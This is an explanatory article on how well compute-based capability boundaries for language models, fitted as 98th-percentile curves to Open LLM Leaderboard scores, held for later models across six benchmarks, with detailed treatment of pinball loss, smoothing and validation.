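# How long compute-based capability boundaries for language models stay valid

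## What is a capability boundary, and what would it mean for one to hold?

A capability boundary is a curve that relates the computation spent on training a language model to the score that the best models reach on a test. Its main use is planning. A developer with a fixed training budget wants to know what score the finished model could reach, and whether the answer will still hold next year, when rivals will have new methods. The relationship between computation and capability also matters to regulators, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that the link between training computation and capability has weakened, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

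*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard and Stanford, is the fullest attempt so far to draw such curves and check them against later models. It used several thousand public models.

### From a training budget to a number

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but often follows instructions poorly. Post-training is all the training after that. It can include instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses; preference training, which steers the model towards answers that raters prefer; distillation, which trains it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model; and reinforcement learning,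 which rewards successful answers. A model's recipe is the combination of data, stages and methods used to train it.

Developers can build many models on one base model. Zhang and colleagues' data contain 633 models built on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released openly.

Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the first phase, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

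C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

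The formula leaves out some of the computation that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N includes only those active parameters.

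Missing information causes much larger errors. *Estimation* gives a 90 per cent range for each entry in the model database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The range is a factor of 3 either way where the developer reported the details, and a factor of about 31 where the estimate rests on guesses, as it does for GPT-4. Open models are mostly at the narrower end, which is one reason to study boundaries on them.

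C excludes post-training compute, so all 633 descendants of Llama 3 8B have the same pre-training compute, regardless of any later training.

### Why a law for loss does not give a test score

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes loss with simple power laws. When the amount of data, D, is the only limit, loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), so ten times as much data cuts loss by about a fifth.

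Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a law with both quantities in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. The fits implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. So even before post-training, two models with equal compute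 can score quite differently, depending on how that compute is divided between parameters and tokens.

A developer who got this allocation right and predicted the loss exactly would still not know the test score. Loss is an average over a large body of text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends on which of the listed answers the model gives the most probability on each question. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how this score is calculated for five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. They then rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed answers counted, and marked the question right if the correct answer had the highest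 probability.

At each step they measured how closely each question's result tracked compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Only 40 per cent did after the rescaling, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A law for loss isn't enough to predict the score, because the score also depends on how probability shifts among specific wrong answers. For example, a small model could give the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 1 per cent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer because it gives that answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

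Post-training then adds more variation, raising some scores and lowering others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 as a base model and 4.92 after instruction tuning on a test of graduate-level science, where guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper earns 100.

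### A high quantile of post-trained scores

Zhang and colleagues sidestep the chain from compute to loss to score. They take finished models, plot each one's test score against the pre-training compute of its base model, and ask how high the scores reach at each level of compute. Their boundary is the 98th percentile: the score that 98 per cent of models with that much compute do not exceed. With z for the base-10 logarithm of compute and q(z) for the boundary,

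Pr(score ≤ q(z), given z) = 0.98

They fit q as a smooth S-shaped curve that never falls as compute grows.

An average would be simpler, but a developer who intends to do post-training well would learn little from it, because public collections of models contain a lot of casual work. Hugging Face, for example, mentions experimental entries that had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning and merging.

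The single best model has the opposite fault, because its score may come from something nobody else can or should repeat. Among the descendants of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small base model, Zhang and colleagues found one with "Benchmaxx" in its name that scored 0.83 on a reasoning test and 0.48 on a mathematics test. The next-best scores on the same base model were 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement in method, while an isolated high score may come from overfitting to the test or from leaked answers.

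Record scores also depend on the number of models. Even if the quality of post-training never changed, a group of 10 models would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one above the true 98th percentile, and a group of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance. A curve through the record scores would therefore bulge upward at compute levels where a popular base model had many post-trained versions. The 98th percentile does not rise with the number of models, though any estimate of it is rough when there are few models at a given compute.

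Only about one model in fifty scores above the curve, so a developer picked at random will almost certainly land below it, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as performance that a developer can expect to reach "with high probability". The boundary is better read as what competitive post-training can achieve, among the models that people chose to release. If a strong recipe is rare among those models, the attainable score may be higher than the curve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Many careless entries would lower the percentile without making any score harder to attain.

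### What the six tests ask

Most of the evidence comes from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran until March 2025 and gave every model the same six tests under the same settings. The test descriptions below follow Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*. The last column gives Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the boundary for models trained with 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the worked case.

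| Test | What it asks | Form of answer | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions about form, such as including a certain keyword | Free text, with a strict check of the form | 0.828 |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of hard task, among them multi-step arithmetic, logic and detecting sarcasm | Multiple choice, 2 to 19 options | 0.700 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Solve the hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions | Free text; the final answer must match exactly | 0.539 |
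| GPQA | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice, 4 options | 0.424 |
| MUSR | Reason through stories of about 1,000 words: murder mysteries, placing objects, allocating teams | Multiple choice, 2, 3 or 5 options | 0.535 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions from many fields, some of which need reasoning | Multiple choice, 10 options | 0.563 |

The scores are not comparable across rows. Random guessing scores 0.25 on GPQA and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, so the GPQA boundary is less than a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the MMLU-Pro boundary is about halfway. Guessing earns almost nothing on MATH Lvl 5. Hugging Face notes that IFEval favours instruction-tuned models, and a base model's IFEval score is weak evidence of how models derived from it will score.

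The figures also pool models from the leaderboard's whole history. This doesn't matter if the boundary stayed the same over that time. Where it was rising, the pooled figure mixes older and newer practice, so a developer starting today should expect to do better than that figure.

### What "holding" can mean

In the simplest sense, a boundary holds if the curve has not moved. To check this, a researcher fits a second curve to newer models and compares it with the old one. If the two agree at every level of compute, the old answer to the developer's question is still right.

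A weaker claim is that the old curve still covers the intended share of new models, meaning that about 98 in 100 score at or below it. If the curve has not moved, coverage will be correct apart from chance variation, but coverage can also be correct when the curve has moved. This is because overall coverage is an average over the models people release, and they may release many more small models than large ones.

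Suppose that 950 of 1,000 new models have small base models and 50 have large ones, and that 19 of the small ones and 10 of the large ones score above the old curve. Overall coverage is then 97.1 per cent, close to the 98 per cent target. But 20 per cent of the large models score above the curve, when only 2 per cent should, so a developer who uses it to plan a large model will aim too low. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by also calculating coverage within bands of similar compute.

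News about AI progress mostly concerns the best score that any model has reached at any compute, rather than the capability boundary. That record can rise every year even if the curve does not move. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. A developer who starts at 10^24 FLOP and follows that trend reaches about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. Wherever the curve still slopes upwards, the score rises too, even if nobody's recipe improves. More entrants also push the record up, for the reason given above.

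The boundary can also rise at low compute without any new record, if new recipes bring small models up to the level large ones had already reached. Hugging Face saw a pattern of this kind among some 7,400 models on the first version of its leaderboard, where the trend went from larger models to smaller ones as performance improved. That trend was in the number of parameters, however, and a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. The 8-billion-parameter model of the worked case takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the same formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Showing that a boundary has moved requires comparing old and new models at equal pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison and found that the boundary for mathematics had risen.

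## How is a boundary estimated from thousands of public models?

To fit a capability boundary, a researcher needs a table of models with their scores and compute, and a rule for choosing a curve. The rule picks the curve of a given shape that has about 2 per cent of the models above it. Most choices in this procedure are technical, but a few change the answer a developer gets.

### The leaderboard table

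The table that Zhang and colleagues released from the second Open LLM Leaderboard has 4,576 rows. Only 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to estimate compute as C ≈ 6 × N × D, so the other 913, a fifth of the table, are left out. *Executive summary*, which sums up an independent reanalysis of the released data, notes that any bias in which models report their token counts also biases the boundary. For instance, if the developers who keep those counts private also do better post-training, the fitted curve will be too low.

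Hugging Face showed each model three worked examples before a BBH question, four before a MATH Lvl 5 problem, five before an MMLU-Pro question and none on the other tests. The fits use raw scores between 0 and 1, but the leaderboard displayed adjusted scores. To adjust a score, Hugging Face subtracted what guessing would earn and rescaled the remainder to run from 0 to 100 (*Scores Normalization*). For example, a raw score of 0.40 on GPQA, which has four options per question, becomes 20.

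The scores contain errors too. MATH Lvl 5 has 1,324 problems, so if a model would solve 54 per cent of such problems in the long run, the choice of problems alone gives its score a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Marking can introduce larger errors. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the leaderboard's old marking program rejected correct answers in formats it could not read. When Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 models submitted by then, the average score rose by 4.66 points.

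The rows are also not fully independent, because many of the models descend from the same base model. Five base models (Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B) have 1,620 descendants between them. Descendants of one base model share a compute value, so they form a vertical column on a plot of score against compute. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's history into four periods, and only 26 base models had ten or more descendants in any period. Hundreds of scores may determine the curve's height at a popular base model, but how the curve changes with compute depends on a few dozen compute values.

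Zhang and colleagues also ran about 2,400 other open models through the same tests. These models came out between April 2024 and March 2026 and never appeared on the leaderboard. The team chose most of them by taking the models with the most "likes" on Hugging Face that the testing software could run, and hand-picked the rest from recent releases by well-known laboratories. They used these models to check the curves. The estimates below come from the leaderboard alone.

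### What the compute axis leaves out

The horizontal axis counts only pre-training compute, so it leaves out steps such as supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card lists both steps for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models.

This omission hardly matters for ordinary fine-tuning. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used for pre-training in the worked case. Even a trillion extra tokens would add only 7 per cent. The omission matters more when the base model had a short pre-training, or when post-training uses long reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate many answers to learn from.

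Leaving out the compute of a teacher model is a bigger gap. Suppose a developer pre-trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and then trains it on solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model that was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher's pre-training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundred times as much, but the student still appears at 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

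The boundary describes what developers reached with a given amount of pre-training and whatever stronger models were available to them at the time. A developer who can download a strong teacher doesn't have to train it, so for that developer the axis is right to leave out the teacher's training compute. However, the boundary overestimates what 6 × 10^22 FLOP can achieve without help from larger models.

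### An S-shaped curve with four numbers

Zhang and colleagues write the boundary as

q(z) = y0 + L × σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

As before, z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor is y0, which on a multiple-choice test should be near the guessing score. L is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, so the ceiling is y0 + L. The slope β controls how quickly the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute, and the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling at z = −a/β.

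The fit restricts the floor, y0, to between 0 and 1, and L to between 0 and 1 − y0, which keeps the ceiling at or below a perfect score. The slope may not be negative, so the boundary can never fall as compute grows. This last limit would describe base models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute quite often scored lower than ones with less, whereas the upper edge of the post-trained scores rose much more consistently.

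Suppose a boundary has y0 = 0.02, L = 0.78, a slope of 1.4 and a midpoint at 10^23.5 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, z is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the sigmoid's input is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and its output is 0.668. The boundary is then 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.668 = 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.28 at 10^23 FLOP and 0.71 at 10^25.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the compute needed for a target score. On this curve, a score of 0.60 needs about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a score of 0.75 needs about 2.6 × 10^25, about fourteen times as much. The curve doesn't reach 0.85 with any amount of compute because its ceiling is 0.80. That ceiling is an estimate, and it can be rough when the data contain few models near the top of the compute range.

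The compute estimates are also uncertain, by about a factor of 3 either way even for well-documented models. If a base model listed at 10^24 FLOP actually used a third or three times that much compute, the invented curve would give 0.42 or 0.64 instead of 0.54. Testing more descendants of the same base model would not average this error away, because it shifts all of them together.

### The pinball loss

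To choose the four numbers, the fitting program needs a measure of how badly a candidate curve fits. The familiar choice, squared error, treats a model above the curve in the same way as one equally far below it, and so yields a curve through the average. The pinball loss treats them differently. Write r for a model's score minus the boundary at its compute, and τ for the intended quantile, here 0.98. Then

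loss = τ × r if the model is above the curve, and (1 − τ) × |r| if it is below

The invented curve is at 0.54 for models with 10^24 FLOP. A model of that size that scores 0.59 is 0.05 above the curve, so its penalty is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. One that scores 0.49 is 0.05 below, and its penalty is only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A model above the curve is therefore penalized 49 times as much as one the same distance below it.

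This ratio puts the curve at the 98th percentile. Suppose 100 models have equal compute and the curve is raised by a small step. The loss falls by 0.98 times the step for each model above the curve and rises by 0.02 times the step for each model below it. With 2 models above and 98 below, the total decrease and increase are both 1.96 times the step, so moving the curve either way doesn't lower the total loss. With 3 models above, raising the curve would still lower it.

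Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of loss on artificial data with a known boundary. Most of the points lay below it, with a few outliers above. At high compute, the squared-error curve fell towards the bulk of the points, while the pinball curve stayed close to the true boundary. The choice of quantile makes a large difference on the real data. In the reanalysis in *Executive summary*, lowering τ from 0.98 to 0.5, so that the curve follows the median model, reduces the estimated scores at 10^24 FLOP by 0.19 on average.

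The suspicious descendant of Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.48 on MATH Lvl 5, while the next best scores 0.08. This outlier has no more influence on the fit than a model just above the curve, because under the pinball loss a model pulls the curve upward equally whether its score is 0.01 or 0.40 above it.

That protection is weaker when a group is small. The leaderboard received 22 descendants of Llama 3.2 1B in the last three months of 2024 and 25 in the three months after. In a group of 22, one model above the curve pulls it up with a weight of 0.98, while the 21 below pull it down with a combined weight of 0.42. The 98th percentile of any group smaller than 50 is its best score. The shared curve is mainly what limits the outlier's effect. Because the boundary is smooth and cannot fall as compute increases, raising it to 0.48 for one small base model would also raise it above many other models with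 similar or greater compute, and each of those would add to the loss.

A researcher can also test a quantile boundary later by checking whether about 98 per cent of new models fall below it, as intended. A curve through record scores can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict how many future models will exceed it.

### Why smoothing puts the curve a little too high

The pinball loss has a corner at r = 0, where its slope jumps from −0.02 to 0.98. Corners cause trouble for the numerical methods that search for the best curve, so Zhang and colleagues round this one off:

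ℓ(r) = (1/κ) × log(1 + e^(κr)) + (τ − 1) × r

The estimate uses κ = 50. The program sums ℓ(r) over all models and adds a small penalty, weighted by λ = 10^−3, that discourages extreme parameter values and keeps the calculation stable.

The rounded loss differs from the sharp one by at most log(2)/κ, or 0.014, and the two are almost identical away from the corner. Rounding can change the height of the curve by more than 0.014.

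The slope of the rounded loss is σ(50r) − 0.02. If the curve can take any height at a given compute, the loss is lowest where the average of σ(50r) over the models there equals 0.02. Under the sharp loss, a model above the curve would count as 1 in this average and a model below as 0, so exactly 2 per cent of models would end up above the curve. Under the rounded loss, models near the curve count as fractions: 0.5 for a model on the curve, 0.27 for one 0.02 below it, 0.08 for one 0.05 below and 0.02 for one 0.078 below. Because models below the curve now add to the average, the curve has to be higher to keep the average at 0.02, and fewer than 2 per cent of models end up above it.

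If every model at some level of compute scored exactly 0.50, smoothing would put the curve at 0.578, above every model's score. Smoothing raises the curve less when scores are more spread out, as real scores are. For normally distributed scores, it raises the curve by about 0.013 if the standard deviation is 0.10 and by about 0.037 if it is 0.03. Smoothing should therefore matter most on tests where scores bunch together. GPQA is likely one of these tests, since raw GPQA scores run only from 0.21 to 0.47 in a copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face, while MATH Lvl 5 scores run from 0 to 0.71.

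The reanalysis in *Executive summary* gives some support to this calculation. The fitted boundaries covered 99.4 per cent of the models used to fit them, against a target of 98 per cent, so about 6 models in 1,000 were above the curve instead of 20. Smoothing would raise coverage, although the rigid S-shape and the penalty may also contribute. Raising κ to 200 in the reanalysis made the corner four times sharper and moved at least one of the six estimated scores at 10^24 FLOP by 0.033.

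Zhang and colleagues found less sensitivity to these settings. When they varied κ from 20 to 1,000 and λ from 10^−4 to 10^−1 on two tests, BBH and MATH Lvl 5, the loss and the coverage on later models barely changed except when λ was very large. Both results can be right, because a curve that is 0.03 too high adds only 0.0006 to the loss for each model below it. A shift that a developer reading off a score would notice therefore barely changes the average loss.

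The extra height also means that if 99.4 per cent of the original models are at or below the curve, later models can improve a little before coverage falls to 98 per cent. Correct coverage on new models is therefore slightly weaker evidence that nothing has changed than it would be if coverage had started at exactly 98 per cent.

### Does the S-shape fit better than the alternatives?

Zhang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with three other ways to draw the boundary. The constant is a single score for all models, regardless of compute. The binwise fit divides the models into bands of similar compute, with roughly equal numbers in each, and gives each band its own score, so the boundary is a series of steps that can go down as well as up.

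The I-spline is a flexible curve that never falls. It is a weighted sum of several fixed curves that also never fall, with each weight zero or greater. A sigmoid then maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting curve can have several steep stretches with plateaus between them, whereas a plain sigmoid has only one steep stretch.

They fitted each of the four to one period's models and checked it on the next period's, within the range of compute that both periods shared. Each figure below is an average of 18 results, from six tests on each of three such pairs of periods. Calibration error is the absolute difference between the share of models at or below the curve and the intended 98 per cent.

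| Fit | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.12% | 3.60% |
| Binwise | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.66% | 2.81% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.83% | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.84% | 2.21% |

Compute clearly helps to estimate the boundary, since all three fits that use it beat the constant on every measure. On the next period's models, the sigmoid's pinball loss is 21 per cent lower than the constant's. The binwise fit has the best calibration on the models it was fitted to but the worst of the three on later models, as one would expect if some of its steps reflect chance features of one period's models.

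The sigmoid and the I-spline perform almost equally well. Their losses on later models differ by 0.00001, and the order reverses in the reanalysis in *Executive summary*, which used its own implementation of each fit (0.00492 for the sigmoid and 0.00494 for the I-spline). The sigmoid is better calibrated, and this held in the reanalysis, at 2.20 per cent against 2.48 for the I-spline. That advantage is still small, because in a band of 50 models, one more model above the curve changes coverage by 2 percentage points.

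Calibration error is also easy to misread at such a high quantile, so the case for the sigmoid rests on its doing well on both calibration error and pinball loss. A useless boundary fixed at a score of 1 would have every model at or below it. Its coverage would be 100 per cent and its calibration error exactly 2 per cent, slightly better than the sigmoid's 2.21. But if the models' scores averaged 0.40, its pinball loss would be 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 per model, more than twice the sigmoid's.

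The better argument for the four-parameter curve is that its parameters are easier to estimate than a flexible curve's when the data contain only a few dozen distinct values of compute. The flexible curve also does not fit later models measurably better. Zhang and colleagues fitted both shapes to GPQA scores that Epoch AI had collected for closed commercial models, using only models with a compute figure, and the two curves were very similar.

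### The scores at 10^24 FLOP

The boundaries at 10^24 FLOP in the table of the six tests, from 0.42 on GPQA to 0.83 on IFEval, come from the sigmoid fitted to all periods together. That compute level is within the observed range, since the base models in the data range from about 2.6 × 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP.

Without a limit on compute, the best scores are higher than the boundary. In the leaderboard copy on Hugging Face, the top raw score on GPQA is 0.47, about 0.05 above the boundary. The top scores on MATH Lvl 5 and MMLU-Pro are 0.71 and 0.73, each about 0.17 above. Some of the difference comes from more training compute. The rest may come from models that score above the boundary for their own compute, or from newer methods, since the fit pools models from all periods.

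The reanalysis in *Executive summary* reproduced all six estimates to within 0.0005, both with Zhang and colleagues' own code and with a program written from the published equations. This confirms the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the estimates, because the reanalysis ran no models and used the same test scores and compute figures. Changing only the degree of smoothing can move an estimate by 0.033, so the third decimal place is of no use for planning and the second is doubtful.

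## Which boundaries held for later models, and which moved?

The boundaries at 10^24 FLOP are based on models from the leaderboard's whole history, so they cannot show whether a curve moved during that time. To find out, Zhang and colleagues divided the models by date into four periods: June 2024 and before, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on models from the next period.

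The boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro held in all three checks. The MATH Lvl 5 boundary was too low in all three. The IFEval boundary was much too low in the first check, slightly too low in the second and high enough in the third.

### Checking a curve one quarter later

In a rolling test like this one, each curve is based on models from a single period. The curve for July to September 2024 excludes earlier models and is checked only against models from the next three months. The three checks therefore test three different curves, each about three months old.

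The check includes a later model only if its compute lies within the range that both periods cover. Otherwise, a curve could fail just because it had no data at that level of compute. The rule also leaves the ends of some curves untested. The curve for July to September 2024 extended to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, but the check on the next quarter's models stopped at 7.85 × 10^24. None of the checks can help a developer who plans to use more compute than any earlier model did.

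Each check gives a coverage error, which is the share of later models at or below the curve minus the intended 0.98. If 50 of 1,000 later models score above the curve, the share is 0.95 and the error is −0.03. A negative error, called under-coverage, means that more than 2 per cent of later models score above the curve.

The table gives the errors from the independent reanalysis of the released data. Averaged over the three pairs, these errors match those from Zhang and colleagues' code to four decimal places.

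| Test | To June 2024, checked on Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024, checked on Oct–Dec 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024, checked on Jan–Mar 2025 | Later models above the curve, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | −0.050 | −0.012 | −0.031 | 4.8% |
| IFEval | −0.067 | −0.008 | +0.019 | 2.6% |
| BBH | +0.014 | +0.016 | +0.008 | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.005 | +0.014 | +0.017 | 0.6% |
| MUSR | +0.016 | +0.018 | +0.013 | 0.5% |
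| GPQA | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.014 | 0.4% |

On MATH Lvl 5, 7.0 per cent of later models were above the curve in the first pair, 3.2 per cent in the second and 5.1 per cent in the third. In the periods used to fit the curves, only 1.4 per cent of models were above them on average, slightly fewer than intended, so the fit itself was not the main problem.

It is less clear whether the IFEval boundary moved, because the evidence that it did comes mostly from the first of three comparisons. The share of models above the curve fell from 8.7 per cent in the first pair to 2.8 per cent in the second and 0.1 per cent in the third. The overall share is only 2.6 per cent because it counts every model equally, and the table's numbers imply that the third pair supplied nearly half of the models. This pattern would fit a burst of improvement in teaching models to follow instructions, after which training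 methods changed less.

Two of the four tests that held, BBH and MUSR, are largely about reasoning, so the table doesn't simply contrast knowledge with mathematics. All four are multiple-choice, and the model writes out no reasoning on them, whereas on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval it writes free text. A method that makes models better at writing out solutions could therefore raise the MATH score and leave the four multiple-choice scores almost unchanged. With only six tests, the effect of the subject is hard to separate from the effect of the format.

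### Where the later models beat the curve

Zhang and colleagues compared separate bands of compute and found the large errors in only a few bands, at middle and high compute. If the whole boundary had risen by the same amount, later models would have beaten the old curve in most bands.

In the first pair, 10.6 per cent of later models in the highest band (7.2 × 10^23 to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP) beat the MATH curve, and 13.5 per cent beat the IFEval curve. The corresponding shares in the period used for fitting were 1.7 and 0.8 per cent. No later model in the lowest band, below 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, beat either curve.

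The third pair is patchier. These are its results for MATH Lvl 5 from the middle of the compute range upwards:

| Compute of the base model (FLOP) | Above the curve, Oct–Dec 2024 (fit) | Above the curve, Jan–Mar 2025 (check) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 to 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| 3.7 to 7.2 × 10^23 | 0% | 0% |
| 7.2 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 to 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.0% | 9.0% |

The 17.5 per cent excess is the largest in the rolling test, but part of it reflects a poor fit, because the curve was already too low for this band in the period it was fitted to. A smooth curve that can never fall fits poorly when one group of models is unusually good for its compute and the next group, with more compute, is weaker. The band is also so narrow that models derived from a single base model may make up most of it. The excess at 1.6 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is better evidence that the boundary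 moved, because the curve fitted that band well at first.

Llama 3 8B is the most popular base model on the leaderboard. Its descendants lie at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, on the border between the two middle bands, and almost none of the models in either band beat the curve. A developer who started from Llama 3 8B in early 2025 would have seen little sign that the MATH boundary was moving.

The four steadier tests also have some small negative errors within bands. In the first pair, for instance, 4.2 per cent of later models trained with 1.6 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP scored above the MMLU-Pro curve. Such results are hard to interpret because a band may contain only a few dozen models.

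### Shuffling the dates

On MATH Lvl 5, any curve might transfer badly to new models, whatever their date. To check this, the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, refitted the curves and repeated the test, five times in all.

With the true dates, the coverage error averaged +0.014 on the four tests whose boundaries held and −0.025 on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, a gap of 0.039. With random dates, the gap shrank to 0.009. The error on MATH Lvl 5 became +0.003, so roughly the intended share of models scored above the curve. The sixfold difference between the two kinds of test in the table therefore depends on the order in which the models appeared.

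Even in the periods used for fitting, coverage on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval is about 0.007 lower than on the other four tests. This explains the remaining 0.009, since a small gap would exist without any change over time.

Shuffling removes every difference between the periods at once, so it can't identify which difference mattered. It could be better post-training, leaked test questions, or a change in which base models people built on. Mistral 7B had 132 descendants in the first period and 49 in the last, while Qwen2.5 14B went from none to 185. If base models that are strong at mathematics supply a growing share of the entries, the share above the curve can grow even without better post-training.

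That third kind of change is still useful to a developer choosing a base model today, because the stronger base is available to everyone. But a developer committed to an older base model may be limited to the same score as before.

### Newer models from outside the leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues also collected models from outside the leaderboard, in a dataset called Proteus-2K. Those from the period when the leaderboard was open show whether the curves depend on who chose to submit a model. Models from after it closed in March 2025 show whether the last curve, which covers January to March 2025, still held as much as a year later.

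On five of the six tests, nearly all of the best new scores still fell below the old boundaries. The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller models. This agrees with the rolling test and extends its finding from one quarter to about a year.

Zhang and colleagues plotted two groups of post-closure models separately. The first group descends from base-model families that were already on the leaderboard, and the second comes from new families, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The second group is a harder test because a new family may involve new pre-training data as well as new post-training.

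The size of the collection is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 2,400 models, and the dataset's Hugging Face listing shows about 2,450 rows, but the table of newly evaluated models in their appendix adds up to only 1,346. That table appears to leave out the models they picked by hand, though closing the gap would take about 1,100 of them, which is a lot for a selection of recent official releases. Adding all 565 rows of a companion dataset would bring the total to only 1,911.

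The appendix table also shows that most of these models are less new than their dates suggest:

| Base models in the appendix table | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the leaderboard's time or earlier, such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 | 1,051 | 78% |
| Newer: Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B | 171 | 13% |
| Others, not broken down | 124 | 9% |

Proteus-2K tests whether another year of post-training practice lifted these older base models above the curve, but it provides much less evidence about new base models. Only 97 of the 1,346 models descend from a listed base model with more than 13 billion parameters (Qwen2.5 32B or Yi 34B), so the evidence for a rise at high compute probably depends heavily on the hand-picked releases.

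The hand-picked models are recent flagships from major laboratories, so they should be better than a typical later model. They can show that it is now possible to beat the old MATH curve, but the share of them that beat it doesn't estimate the share among all new models. The selection strengthens the conclusion that the old curves held on the other five tests, because these models were more likely than typical later models to beat them.

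### Measuring by size instead of compute

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary as a function of parameter count and date. Even on MMLU-Pro, the fitted boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.15 at the earliest date in the data to 0.52 at the latest. On MATH Lvl 5, it rose from 0.03 to 0.94.

These figures are compatible with a stable MMLU-Pro boundary for a given amount of training compute, because compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 30 trillion. If developers train newer models of the same size on far more text, those models use more compute and score higher even though the boundary hasn't changed.

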